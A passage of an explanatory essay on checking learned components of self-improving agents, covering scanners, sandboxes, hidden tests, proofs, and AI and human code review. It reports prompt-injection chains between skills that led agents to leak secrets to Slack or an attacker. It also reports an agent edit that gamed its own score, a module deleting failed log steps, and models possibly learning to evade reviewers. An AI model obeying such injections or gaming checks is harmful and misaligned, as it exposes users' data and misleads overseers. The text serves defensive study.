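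The scanners' findings still differed widely after they were translated into a common vocabulary. Four scanners had reported on 386 marketplace skills, and 79.9 percent of the combinations of a skill and a mechanism were each reported by only one scanner. For 317 skills already known to be malicious, scanned with three tools, the figure was 82.4 percent. These percentages still overstate the disagreement somewhat, because a common vocabulary does not remove every difference in classification.

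Running several scanners therefore finds more faults but also raises more false alarms. Two of the four marketplace scanners together covered 91.5 percent of everything the four reported, but that figure excludes any faults that all four missed. Gao and colleagues warn that several "low risk" verdicts are not independent evidence of safety if the scanners look for the same mechanisms.

### Faults between skills

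An agent can combine skills in ways that none of their authors planned. In their October 2026 study, Gandhi and colleagues found two faults caused by such combinations among four published skills, although their scanner had found nothing wrong with any of the four individually.

One of these skills retrieves old conversations, and another posts messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker can hide a command in a bug report that the agent reads, and the command stays in the stored conversation. If the agent later retrieves that conversation and obeys the command, it posts private information to Slack. In a test with fake secrets, an agent running on GLM-5 obeyed in 7 of 12 runs, and one running on GPT-5.2-Codex in 2 of 12. In the other pair, one skill monitors news feeds and the other, a diagnostic skill, has access to a login token. Text planted in a feed could make the agent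 send the token to an attacker.

Fixed rules had trouble finding these links. The conversation reader and the Slack skill share no files or variables, and neither calls the other, so the rules found no connection. A language model had to suggest that the agent might carry text from one to the other. Of 267 risky combinations from a benchmark, the rules alone detected 146, with no false alarms. With the model's suggestions, the scanner detected almost all 267 but also raised false alarms.

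*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) introduces the benchmark and reports that skills almost harmless on their own led to successful attacks in more than 33 percent of trials when one skill could pass data to another.

Checking every pair of skills is possible, but the number of pairs grows quickly. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned all 211,575 pairs of 651 skills that had each passed a capability check. The scanner flagged 22.25 percent of the pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden combination of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. A pair can match several forbidden combinations, and from a human audit of 200 matches, they estimated that only 18.2 percent of all matches were real risks.

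A dangerous combination of skills also does not always lead to harm. Wang and colleagues gave agents pairs of skills that made it possible to download and run a program, and directly asked them to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, agents complied most often with no skills installed, so compliance depended more on the model than on the particular pair of skills.

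Fewer pairs need checking when a search changes one component at a time. If the agent already has 20 tools, adding a memory module creates 20 new pairs and leaves the existing 190 unchanged. Checking pairs would still miss a harmful chain of three or more components in which every pair is harmless.

A scanner can only help with changes it checks. A 2026 case study by Lin, Deng and colleagues in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* found that a security scanner stopped only 1 of 40 test cases because it hardly covered the path by which the agent changed itself.

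### Sandboxed runs

A sandbox protects the rest of the computer from the component running inside it, whether or not anyone reviews what the component did. It can also be used for inspection if it records the component's actions and someone has decided in advance which actions are unacceptable. The inspector supplies the component, a set of tasks and some bait, such as a fake password. The sandbox logs the files, network connections and tools that the component uses. If the fake password appears in an outgoing message, a program can reject the component without anyone having to judge intent.

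Running a component can show what is unclear from its code. The code that SkillScan wrongly passed assembled web addresses from pieces, and a log of the run would show the full address. But a log only records what happened on the chosen tasks, so a component that misbehaves only on the first day of the month will look fine if it is tested on any other day. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky published skills, therefore needed human experts to confirm that each task could expose the skill's risk in the sandbox.

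The sandbox can also hide a fault by being too strict. Without network access, a component that would have sent data may stop earlier with an error. Gandhi and colleagues met a similar problem when they tested fixes for 55 confirmed findings. They replayed each attack three times and checked that the skill could still do its normal job. The fix worked in all three replays for 47 findings and gave partial protection for six. They could not test the other two because the sandbox did not allow the installation.

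Three replays can easily miss a working attack when a language model decides what happens. An attack that succeeds in 2 of 12 runs, like the Slack attack on GPT-5.2-Codex, has a (5/6)³, or 58 percent, chance of failing in all three replays even if nothing has been fixed. An inspector would need 17 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. It's better to record where the attack stopped, because a log showing that the runtime refused the message to Slack is much stronger evidence than a run in which the agent happened not to send one.

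### Held-out and hidden tests

A held-out test uses tasks that played no part in the search. A hidden test also keeps the tasks, and often the scoring code, where the agent cannot read them. If a component scores much lower on these tests than on the search tasks, it has probably learned something specific to the search tasks. Some self-improving systems use such tests to decide which changes to keep. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the AIDE² system keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation.

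Even good hidden tests miss many faults. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Its fixes passed all the hidden tests for 85.0 percent of the issues. AI auditors then wrote new tests for each passing fix, and a new test counted only if the developers' fix passed it and Claude's failed. The audit rejected almost a third of the fixes that had passed the hidden tests, which left 58.2 percent of the issues with a good fix. Some of the rejected fixes may differ only harmlessly from the developers' version, because the audit treated that version as correct in every detail.

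Tests also miss effects they do not measure. The refund-granting agent, for example, would get an excellent score on a hidden test of customer ratings. Hidden tests gradually stop being hidden if the search uses them often, because each decision to keep or reject a design reveals a little about the tasks. After many rounds the search may have adapted to them, so the final evaluation needs tasks that have not influenced any earlier decision.

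### From proof of benefit to benchmark scores

Tests sample a component's behavior, whereas a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. This was the attraction of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it would work. The machine runs an ordinary problem solver next to a proof searcher, which looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

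utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search

The machine switches to the new program when it finds a valid proof. The proof must also account for the possibility that further search might find a better replacement, so each switch is globally optimal with respect to the machine's assumptions and its stated utility.

Requiring a proof makes sense because the new program can replace almost everything, including the proof searcher. After a bad switch, no working check might be left to undo it.

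The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the requirement to prove that a change is beneficial, because such a proof would need a precise description of the tasks and of how the language model reacts to each change in its code or prompt. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) calls such proof obligations intractable and adds that higher benchmark scores do not by themselves establish safety.

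A proof of benefit would not have prevented objective hacking either. If a Gödel machine's utility had been the score for avoiding faked tool calls, a proof in favor of Agent 114's edit could have been valid, because the edit raised that score to the maximum. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) makes the related formal point that a gap between the measured objective and the intended one can lower the true score, even if the system never changes its goals.

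Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a compromise that replaces the proof with a statistical test. The difficulty is that a long search gets many chances to be lucky. Suppose that a search tests 43 designs, none of them a real improvement, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or 89 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore give the whole search a limited budget for errors. If test *k* may wrongly accept a design with probability α*ₖ*, then

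P(any wrong acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

One way to keep the sum below 5 percent is to start the allowance at 2.5 percent and halve it after every test. By the tenth test, the allowance is about 0.005 percent, so a real but modest improvement will probably fail unless the evaluation is very large. Like the proof, the certificate covers only the objective someone specified.

### What a proof can cover

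Proofs are much more practical for narrow properties of a program. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding nontrivial questions about the behavior of every possible program, but a short proof may still exist for a particular program. A prover takes the program and a precise statement about it, called a specification, and returns a proof, a refutation or, if it runs out of time, nothing. A small, trusted program checks each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

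In about a year, AI has become far better at proving programs correct. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues) reported how often language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. The models succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, but only 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to supply more of it. In the original 2025 study of VERINA, a set of 189 verification tasks in Lean, the best model proved 4.9 percent.

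By October 2026, a system described in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) had proved or refuted all 189. It uses an ordinary commercial model, Anthropic's Fable 5, without further training. The model breaks a proof into parts and gives them to copies of itself, which can do the same. It cannot edit the statement it has to prove, so it cannot succeed by weakening it.

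They then made a harder test from programs written in Rust and translated into Lean. These programs have practical complications, such as numbers that can become too large for the space reserved for them. The system proved 52.7 percent of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. It reached no result on nearly all the others, so those may still be true.

Even this harder test covers only pure functions, whose result depends only on their input. It leaves out programs that keep information between calls, as memory components are designed to do.

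Writing the specification is now often harder than finding the proof. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification for each issue, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85 percent to between 94 and 96 percent, depending on the proof system. Part of the gain came from learning which code to change, but about 7 percentage points remained after allowing for that. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

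In a separate test of specification writing, AI auditors accepted between 46 and 61 percent of the model's specifications. The most common problem was that a specification correctly described only some of the required behavior, so a program could satisfy it and still be wrong.

A valid proof also depends on assumptions that it does not establish. Ma and colleagues had to assume that the specification expressed what people wanted, that their summaries of existing functions were accurate, and that the verified program behaved the same as the Python code in actual use. They tested these assumptions extensively but could not prove them. Learned components are also usually written in Python, so they would need the same kind of translation or a verifier that works on Python directly.

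For the shop's memory module, an inspector could try to prove two statements:

1. For every log and every reply from the language model, `general_update` leaves the log unchanged.
2. For every task, each old case that `general_retrieve` returns belongs to the customer in that task.

Both statements are false for the original module, and a prover could show this with small counterexamples. A log with one failed step is enough to refute the first. After a repair, a proof would cover every possible reply from the language model, which no number of test runs could do.

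The second statement has the weakness that Ma and colleagues often found. It covers the old cases but not the general rules, which a language model writes from the same conversations. A rule could contain one customer's name and appear in every other customer's conversation, and the proof would still be valid. The inspector could add a third statement requiring that each rule be used only with the customer it came from, but then the agent could no longer apply what it learned from one customer to another. Before a prover could check for unnecessary refunds, somebody would have to define "unnecessary" precisely.

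## Review by AI models

An AI reviewer is a model that examines a component or a code change and reports faults. It can address questions that a scanner or prover cannot settle. For example, a language model can read the shop's refund policy and judge whether a rule seems to break it, even without a precise definition of an unnecessary refund. However, the reviewer may miss real faults or report false ones.

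Most measurements of AI reviewers come from pull requests, which are code changes that a programmer submits for review before merging them into the main program. These measurements apply only roughly to learned components.

### From a code change to a ranked list of faults

Early AI reviewers usually received only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. Current reviewers are agents with a copy of the whole repository (the program's files and their history), tools for searching it, and often a sandbox for running code.

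Suppose such a reviewer examines the shop's memory module. It reads the new code and its description, then looks for other code that uses the conversation log. It finds that the evaluator reads the log after `general_update` has run, and hypothesizes that the update deletes failed steps that the evaluator needs. To test this, it writes a short program that creates a log with one failed step, calls the update and counts the steps that remain. If the evaluator has its own copy of the log, the reviewer drops the finding. Otherwise it keeps the finding, adds the test result as evidence, and ranks it against the other faults by severity.

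In practice, AI reviewers spend little of their time on such tests. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded what ten models did while reviewing pull requests. The models spent 75 percent of their turns reading and searching files, and only 8 percent running code. But running code sometimes revealed bugs that other models missed. For example, when Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a video downloader, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on them. The code found the video's identifier on only two of the nine live-stream pages it tried.

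### OpenAI's reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer builds on CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI system for simpler tasks. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again.

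Few changes to an AI reviewer improve both precision and recall. Prompting it to report only critical problems that are certain raises precision but lowers recall, and prompting it to report every possible problem does the opposite. Access to the repository improves both because the reviewer can check whether a possible problem is real. For example, if a function would crash on an empty list, the reviewer can look up whether any other code ever passes it one.

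OpenAI runs the reviewer on all its internal pull requests. The reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud, and 46 percent of those comments lead the author to change the code. Of its comments on pull requests written by people, 53 percent do. These rates don't measure precision, since an author may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change because of a wrong one. They don't measure recall either, since the reviewer may have missed faults in the 64 percent of Codex's pull requests that it didn't comment on.

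Trębacz and colleagues measured a new reviewer's recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and varied how much computation the new reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. With less computation, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. AI models write all the code in a learned component, so a review that uses little computation may miss more there than tests on human code would suggest.

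### When a comment is worth making

Someone has to read every comment, and developers soon stop using a reviewer that often wastes their time. OpenAI therefore accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if it is, *V* is the cost of having a person verify it, and *F* is the further damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if the result is positive, which means that

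*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose a correct comment saves 120 minutes of repair work, verifying a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Checking a comment then saves time on average if its probability of being correct is above 30/140, or about 21 percent, so a reviewer whose comments are wrong three times out of four would still be worth reading.

Verification can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz recalls thinking that a comment was wrong and taking an hour to find out that it was right. If verification takes 60 minutes, the break-even point rises to 57 percent.

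In a safety inspection, a missed fault may lose people far more time. If it loses them 100 hours, and the other two losses are again 10 and 20 minutes, a comment is worth making when it has a 0.5 percent chance of being right. A reviewer tuned for ordinary pull requests would not report a suspicion with a 5 percent chance of being right, although the inspector would want to know about it. Such a low threshold creates a lot of work. If each comment has a 1 percent chance of being right, people spend about 50 hours on verification and false alarms for each fault they find. This is less than the 100 hours they would lose by missing the fault, but they need to have the 50 hours available.

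OpenAI makes a similar distinction. The automatic checks it uses while training a coding model prioritize catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms, because no developer has to read the results. Reviewing designs during a search is closer to these training checks, since a program can send a suspicious design back to the meta agent for repair. However, Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained hard against a checker may learn to pass its checks in ways that make the code worse for people.

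Asking for a longer list can raise recall. Yang and colleagues changed the prompt from asking for only important findings to asking for all findings, ranked. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall within its first five findings from 65.6 to 71.3 percent for bugs that people had found before the code was merged, at roughly the same cost. Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer lists, gained almost nothing. The experiment scored only whether a known bug was on the list, so it did not count false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticize correct code more often, so an inspector who changes the prompt should also test it on sound components.

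### Anthropic's reviewer

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that assigns several agents to each pull request. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest. Larger changes get more agents. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Only a person can approve a change.

Before Anthropic introduced an AI system to review its code, 16 percent of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments. Afterwards, 54 percent did. The system reported findings on 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31 percent of those with fewer than 50. One of the small pull requests changed a single line and looked routine, but the system marked it as critical because it would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer later said that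 they would not have noticed the problem.

Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. The actual false-alarm rate is probably higher, because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. At OpenAI, authors make no change in response to about half of the comments.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a test of the company's automated reviewer on past bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. It found that the reviewer would have flagged about a third of them before release. These bugs had escaped the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than average. But preventing the incidents would also have required someone to act on the right comment, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

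Both companies tested their own products on their own code and had a commercial interest in good results. Neither compared its reviewer with a competitor's on the same changes.

### Tests on known bugs

Yang and colleagues built a more controlled test from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found either before or after the code was merged. The reviewer received the repository as it was at the time, without being told that there was a bug. Three AI judges decided whether its review had identified the bug.

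Claude Opus 5 included the known bug in its first five findings 71.9 percent of the time, at an average cost of about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7 percent of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but only 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and they ran the models in the company's own Copilot software, but this matters less for the comparison between models because every model had the same harness.

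The reviewers' recall was up to 25.5 percentage points lower on 800 pull requests from two private repositories at a large company than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the gap in recall. Models may also have learned a lot about popular open-source projects in training. A learned component is code that no model has seen, and its faults often depend on the rest of the agent, so the private-repository results are probably a better guide to how well models would review one.

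Other tests produced lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on 174 pull requests, each with one known bug, and the best system found about a third of the bugs. Their models were older or smaller, and half of the configurations made only one model call on the diff. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), several commercial and open-source reviewers raised about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The models, tools and types of fault differ too much to average these results into a general recall rate.

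Pereira and colleagues also found that AI judges rated 78.0 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool detected only 8.1 percent of the known bugs. Anyone choosing an AI reviewer should therefore test it on known faults. For learned components, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 would be a good test case.

### Why reviewers miss faults

When the AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of reviews and reported some problem with it in 80.2 percent, but correctly identified the bug in 56.2 percent.

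Finding some bugs required knowledge of other files or an outside library. In other cases, the author's explanation misled the reviewer. For example, a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, contained a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was meant to do, and every model accepted the condition as correct.

Meta agents write comments and descriptions too. Agent 114's edit came with a comment about a structured format, and the shop's module includes the explanation "keep the record short" for deleting failed steps. Removing comments before the review might prevent this mistake, but it would also remove accurate information about the design. It may be better to have one reviewer work without the comments and another compare them with what the code does.

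Reviewers also had more trouble with larger changes and with changes meant to fix a bug. Adjusted for size and other factors, their odds of finding a bug were about half as high in a bug-fixing pull request as in one that added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it may have broken. In a search like ALMA, the meta agent makes most changes to improve on an earlier design, so reviewers of those changes could easily have the same problem.

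### An author reviewing its own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, show why it is a bad idea to ask the meta agent whether the code it has just written is safe, even though this is the simplest way to arrange a review. They had ten models rate code and other actions, sometimes in the conversation where the model had produced them and sometimes in a new one.

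Models judged their own work more leniently in the conversation where they had produced it than in a new one, especially when the work was bad. In one experiment, models rated their own fixes for software bugs. In a new conversation, a fix that worked had a 99 percent chance of receiving a higher rating than one that failed. When the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply, the figure fell to 89 percent. In another experiment, the model had added a security flaw to the code because of instructions planted in the repository. Models were up to five times as likely to approve this code in the conversation where they had written it.

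The bias depended on the code appearing as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the code was not enough to cause it, and giving the model more time to reason did not reliably reduce it. The bias was much weaker for code from another model or a person, so testing a self-reviewing agent on such code can make it look more reliable than it is.

Starting a new conversation for the review takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it, but it may not always help much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared review in the original conversation with review in a new one, using programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with planted errors. A score combining precision and recall was 27.1 percent in the original conversation and 28.6 percent in a new one, which is not a significant difference.

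### Similar models and similar mistakes

A new conversation removes the history, but the reviewer still has the same weights as the author. If both have wrongly learned that a library function is safe, the author will use it and the reviewer will approve it. A model from another company may have learned the same error from similar data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

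A model that grades other models will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company as the grader.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

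κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the observed agreement and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly, and each question has three wrong options. Independent models would both be right on 81 percent of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 percent, so *c*ₑ is 81.3 percent. If the two models actually agree on 91 percent, κ is about 0.52. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

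Goel and colleagues used nine models as judges and found that each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a more accurate Llama model 67 percent correct. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes more similar to one another's.

A second review helps less when the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses 30 percent of faults and their misses are independent, 9 percent of faults get past both. If the second reviewer misses 70 percent of the faults that the first one missed, that share rises to 21 percent.

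The size of this effect in code review is uncertain. The studies by Kim et al. and Goel et al. used models that are now old and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which models answer without running tests. A model reviewing code can run the program and correct a mistaken judgment. However, it must first choose a test that would reveal the mistake, and similar models may overlook the same test.

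### Does a different model help?

Experiments on review itself have mixed results. Song used 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a model from another company found 56.7 percent. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer, not a different one. The data also have problems, since Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and could not verify the remaining same-model records.

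In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 programming-contest problems, then had each model review both sets of programs. The reviewer could not run the code, and it returned either the original program or a corrected version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all the tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
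|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 considerably improved the programs it had written itself, so being the same model as the author did not stop it from finding mistakes. But it made Claude's programs worse, fixing 3 and breaking 13 that had worked. Inspectors should therefore test any program repaired by an AI reviewer as if it were a new design, especially if the reviewer is weaker than the author.

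When Yang and colleagues combined three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviews together found 68.0 percent of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged and 53.6 percent of those found later. Combining reviews by three different models gave 66.8 and 52.8 percent. With 500 bugs in each group, these differences are too small to show that either combination is better. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6 and 49.0 percent, so the second and third reviews added only a few points at more than three times the cost.

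This experiment is the largest of the three, and it used real bugs and reviewers that could run code. It suggests that an inspector should first look for the most capable reviewer and add a different model only if it finds known faults that the first one missed.

Another reason not to rely on one reviewer for a long time is that the model writing the code may learn to get past it. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz and colleagues are watching for signs of this. They cannot measure it directly, but so far the reviewer seems about as effective on Codex's code as on human code. A search could run into the same problem even if the model learns nothing. If the search discards every design the reviewer rejects, the remaining faults are the ones the reviewer misses, and later designs inherit them.

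### Judgment without an answer key

A reviewer can check a bug report by running the code, but whether a component serves its intended purpose is often a matter of judgment, and AI models may be much worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested such judgment by having models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

People found this difficult too. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by an AI model. Before discussing their ratings, they agreed on 53 percent of the comparisons, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that other researchers would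 agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer on 60 percent of the pairs. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5, the best bug finder in the study by Yang and colleagues. The test's 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably, because a model's score can easily be off by ten points.

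The test measures agreement with particular people, who may have been wrong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Judging research is probably also harder than checking a customer service rule against a written refund policy.

Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The same error could easily occur in an inspection, so an inspector who asks a model to choose between two designs should ask once in each order and distrust any preference that changes.

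The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The shop's module asks a model what earned a high rating, and "offer a refund early" answers that question well. A reviewer who sees the question may approve the rule for that reason, so it is safer to show only the rule and the refund policy.

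## Review by people

An AI reviewer can check a rule against the shop's refund policy, but a person has to decide whether the policy is right. Suppose the policy allows refunds only for damaged goods, and the memory module has learned to refund any order under $10 after one complaint. A reviewer applying the policy would report a violation. The shop's owner might conclude that arguing over $10 costs more than it saves, and change the policy. The owner might also realize that the search should never have optimized customer ratings.

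### Decisions that belong to people

Tests, proofs and AI reviewers all need a statement of what the component should do. People supply that statement and can revise it when a component exposes a mistake in it. They also decide how much risk to accept. If tests suggest that the module will reveal a customer's address once in 100,000 conversations, the decision to use it still depends on how much harm a leak would do and what the shop has promised its customers.

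People make these decisions because the goals are theirs, even though their judgment is not always better than a model's. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test based on its researchers' sessions with Claude. At 129 points where a researcher took a detour, a judge model rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggested next step above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. A team that always followed the model would have avoided some detours but overridden many good decisions.

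Someone also has to take responsibility for the decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Many wanted each AI-written pull request to come from a person who had tested the code, could explain it and would maintain it. The paper also cites a count of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories, of which 118 had a policy on AI contributions, and 74 percent of those policies required human involvement. A learned component has no human author, so the person who approves it may be the first who can take responsibility for it.

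### How fast a person can read code

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the classic method of code inspection, which comes from IBM. The team has four members: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each member first studies the code alone. Then they meet, and one of them talks the others through every branch of the program while the group looks for errors. They record each error but leave the repair for later. For operating-system code, Fagan gives a pace of 125 lines per hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. A team inspecting an insurance company's program went about four times as fast.

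That program had 4,439 statements. Inspections of its design and code found 82 percent of the errors that anyone discovered up to six months after release, and testing found the rest. The true recall may be lower, because the calculation leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

Individual readers find fewer defects. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Code reviews done at 200 lines per hour or less found somewhat more than half of the defects.

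Smart Bear, a company that sells review software, studied 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. In its write-up on CMCrossroads, the company recommends reading at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 500 lines per hour, and for no longer than 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines per hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Reviewers found sharply fewer defects per line in reviews of more than 200 lines. Some of this drop may occur because large changes can contain many routine lines with few defects to find.

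All these measurements come from code that people wrote, long before AI agents existed.

### What reviewers comment on

Most reviews today are much less formal than Fagan's. A colleague opens the change in a review tool, comments on some lines, and approves it or asks for corrections. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) classified 570 comments from such reviews at Microsoft. Only 14 percent were about defects, mostly simple mistakes in logic, and five comments concerned security. Another 29 percent suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Yet programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code.

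The reviewers' biggest difficulty was understanding why the author had made the change. In a survey of 873 programmers, 91 percent said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Most also said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Reviewers who didn't understand a change often talked to its author.

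Nobody knows the files of a new learned component yet, and a model wrote them. An inspector can ask the meta agent why it wrote a function, but then has to check the answer against the code.

### Pull requests written by agents

Agent-written code often has no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61 percent. Of those that were reviewed, 59 percent were reviewed only by AI and 10 percent only by people. A person took part in reviewing about 16 percent of all the pull requests.

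Much of this apparent neglect of AI code comes from differences between projects. Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests within the same repositories, where a person took part in reviewing 30 percent of agents' pull requests and 31 percent of people's.

Reviewers did, however, comment differently on agents' pull requests. About 26 percent of human comments on them were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 percent on people's pull requests. Most of the other comments fell into one broad category that includes both detailed criticism and a simple "looks good to me", so the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the code. Some people may also have read it without commenting.

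*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations and reports 11.8 percent more rounds of exchange when people review AI-written code than when they review human-written code. A related code change followed without further exchanges with an AI in 17.5 percent of the reviews of AI code, compared with 47.6 percent for human code. Agents often reply with another comment, so some changes probably came later in the conversation.

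*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites an earlier study in which project maintainers merged 83.8 percent of agent-assisted pull requests. They merged 54.9 percent of those, or about 46 percent of the total, without further changes. Many of the unchanged pull requests may have been good as they were. None of these studies planted known faults, so they cannot show how many faults the reviewers missed.

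### More code for each reviewer

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Its customers reported the same problem, with many pull requests getting "skims rather than deep reads". By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code.

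Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but the number of lines still matters to reviewers, who have to read them. A reviewer who used to read 200 lines per hour and now has eight times as much code to cover in the same time would have to read 1,600 lines per hour. That is well above the speed at which, according to the Cisco study, reviewers are probably not reading the code. This increase in reading is one reason Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer.

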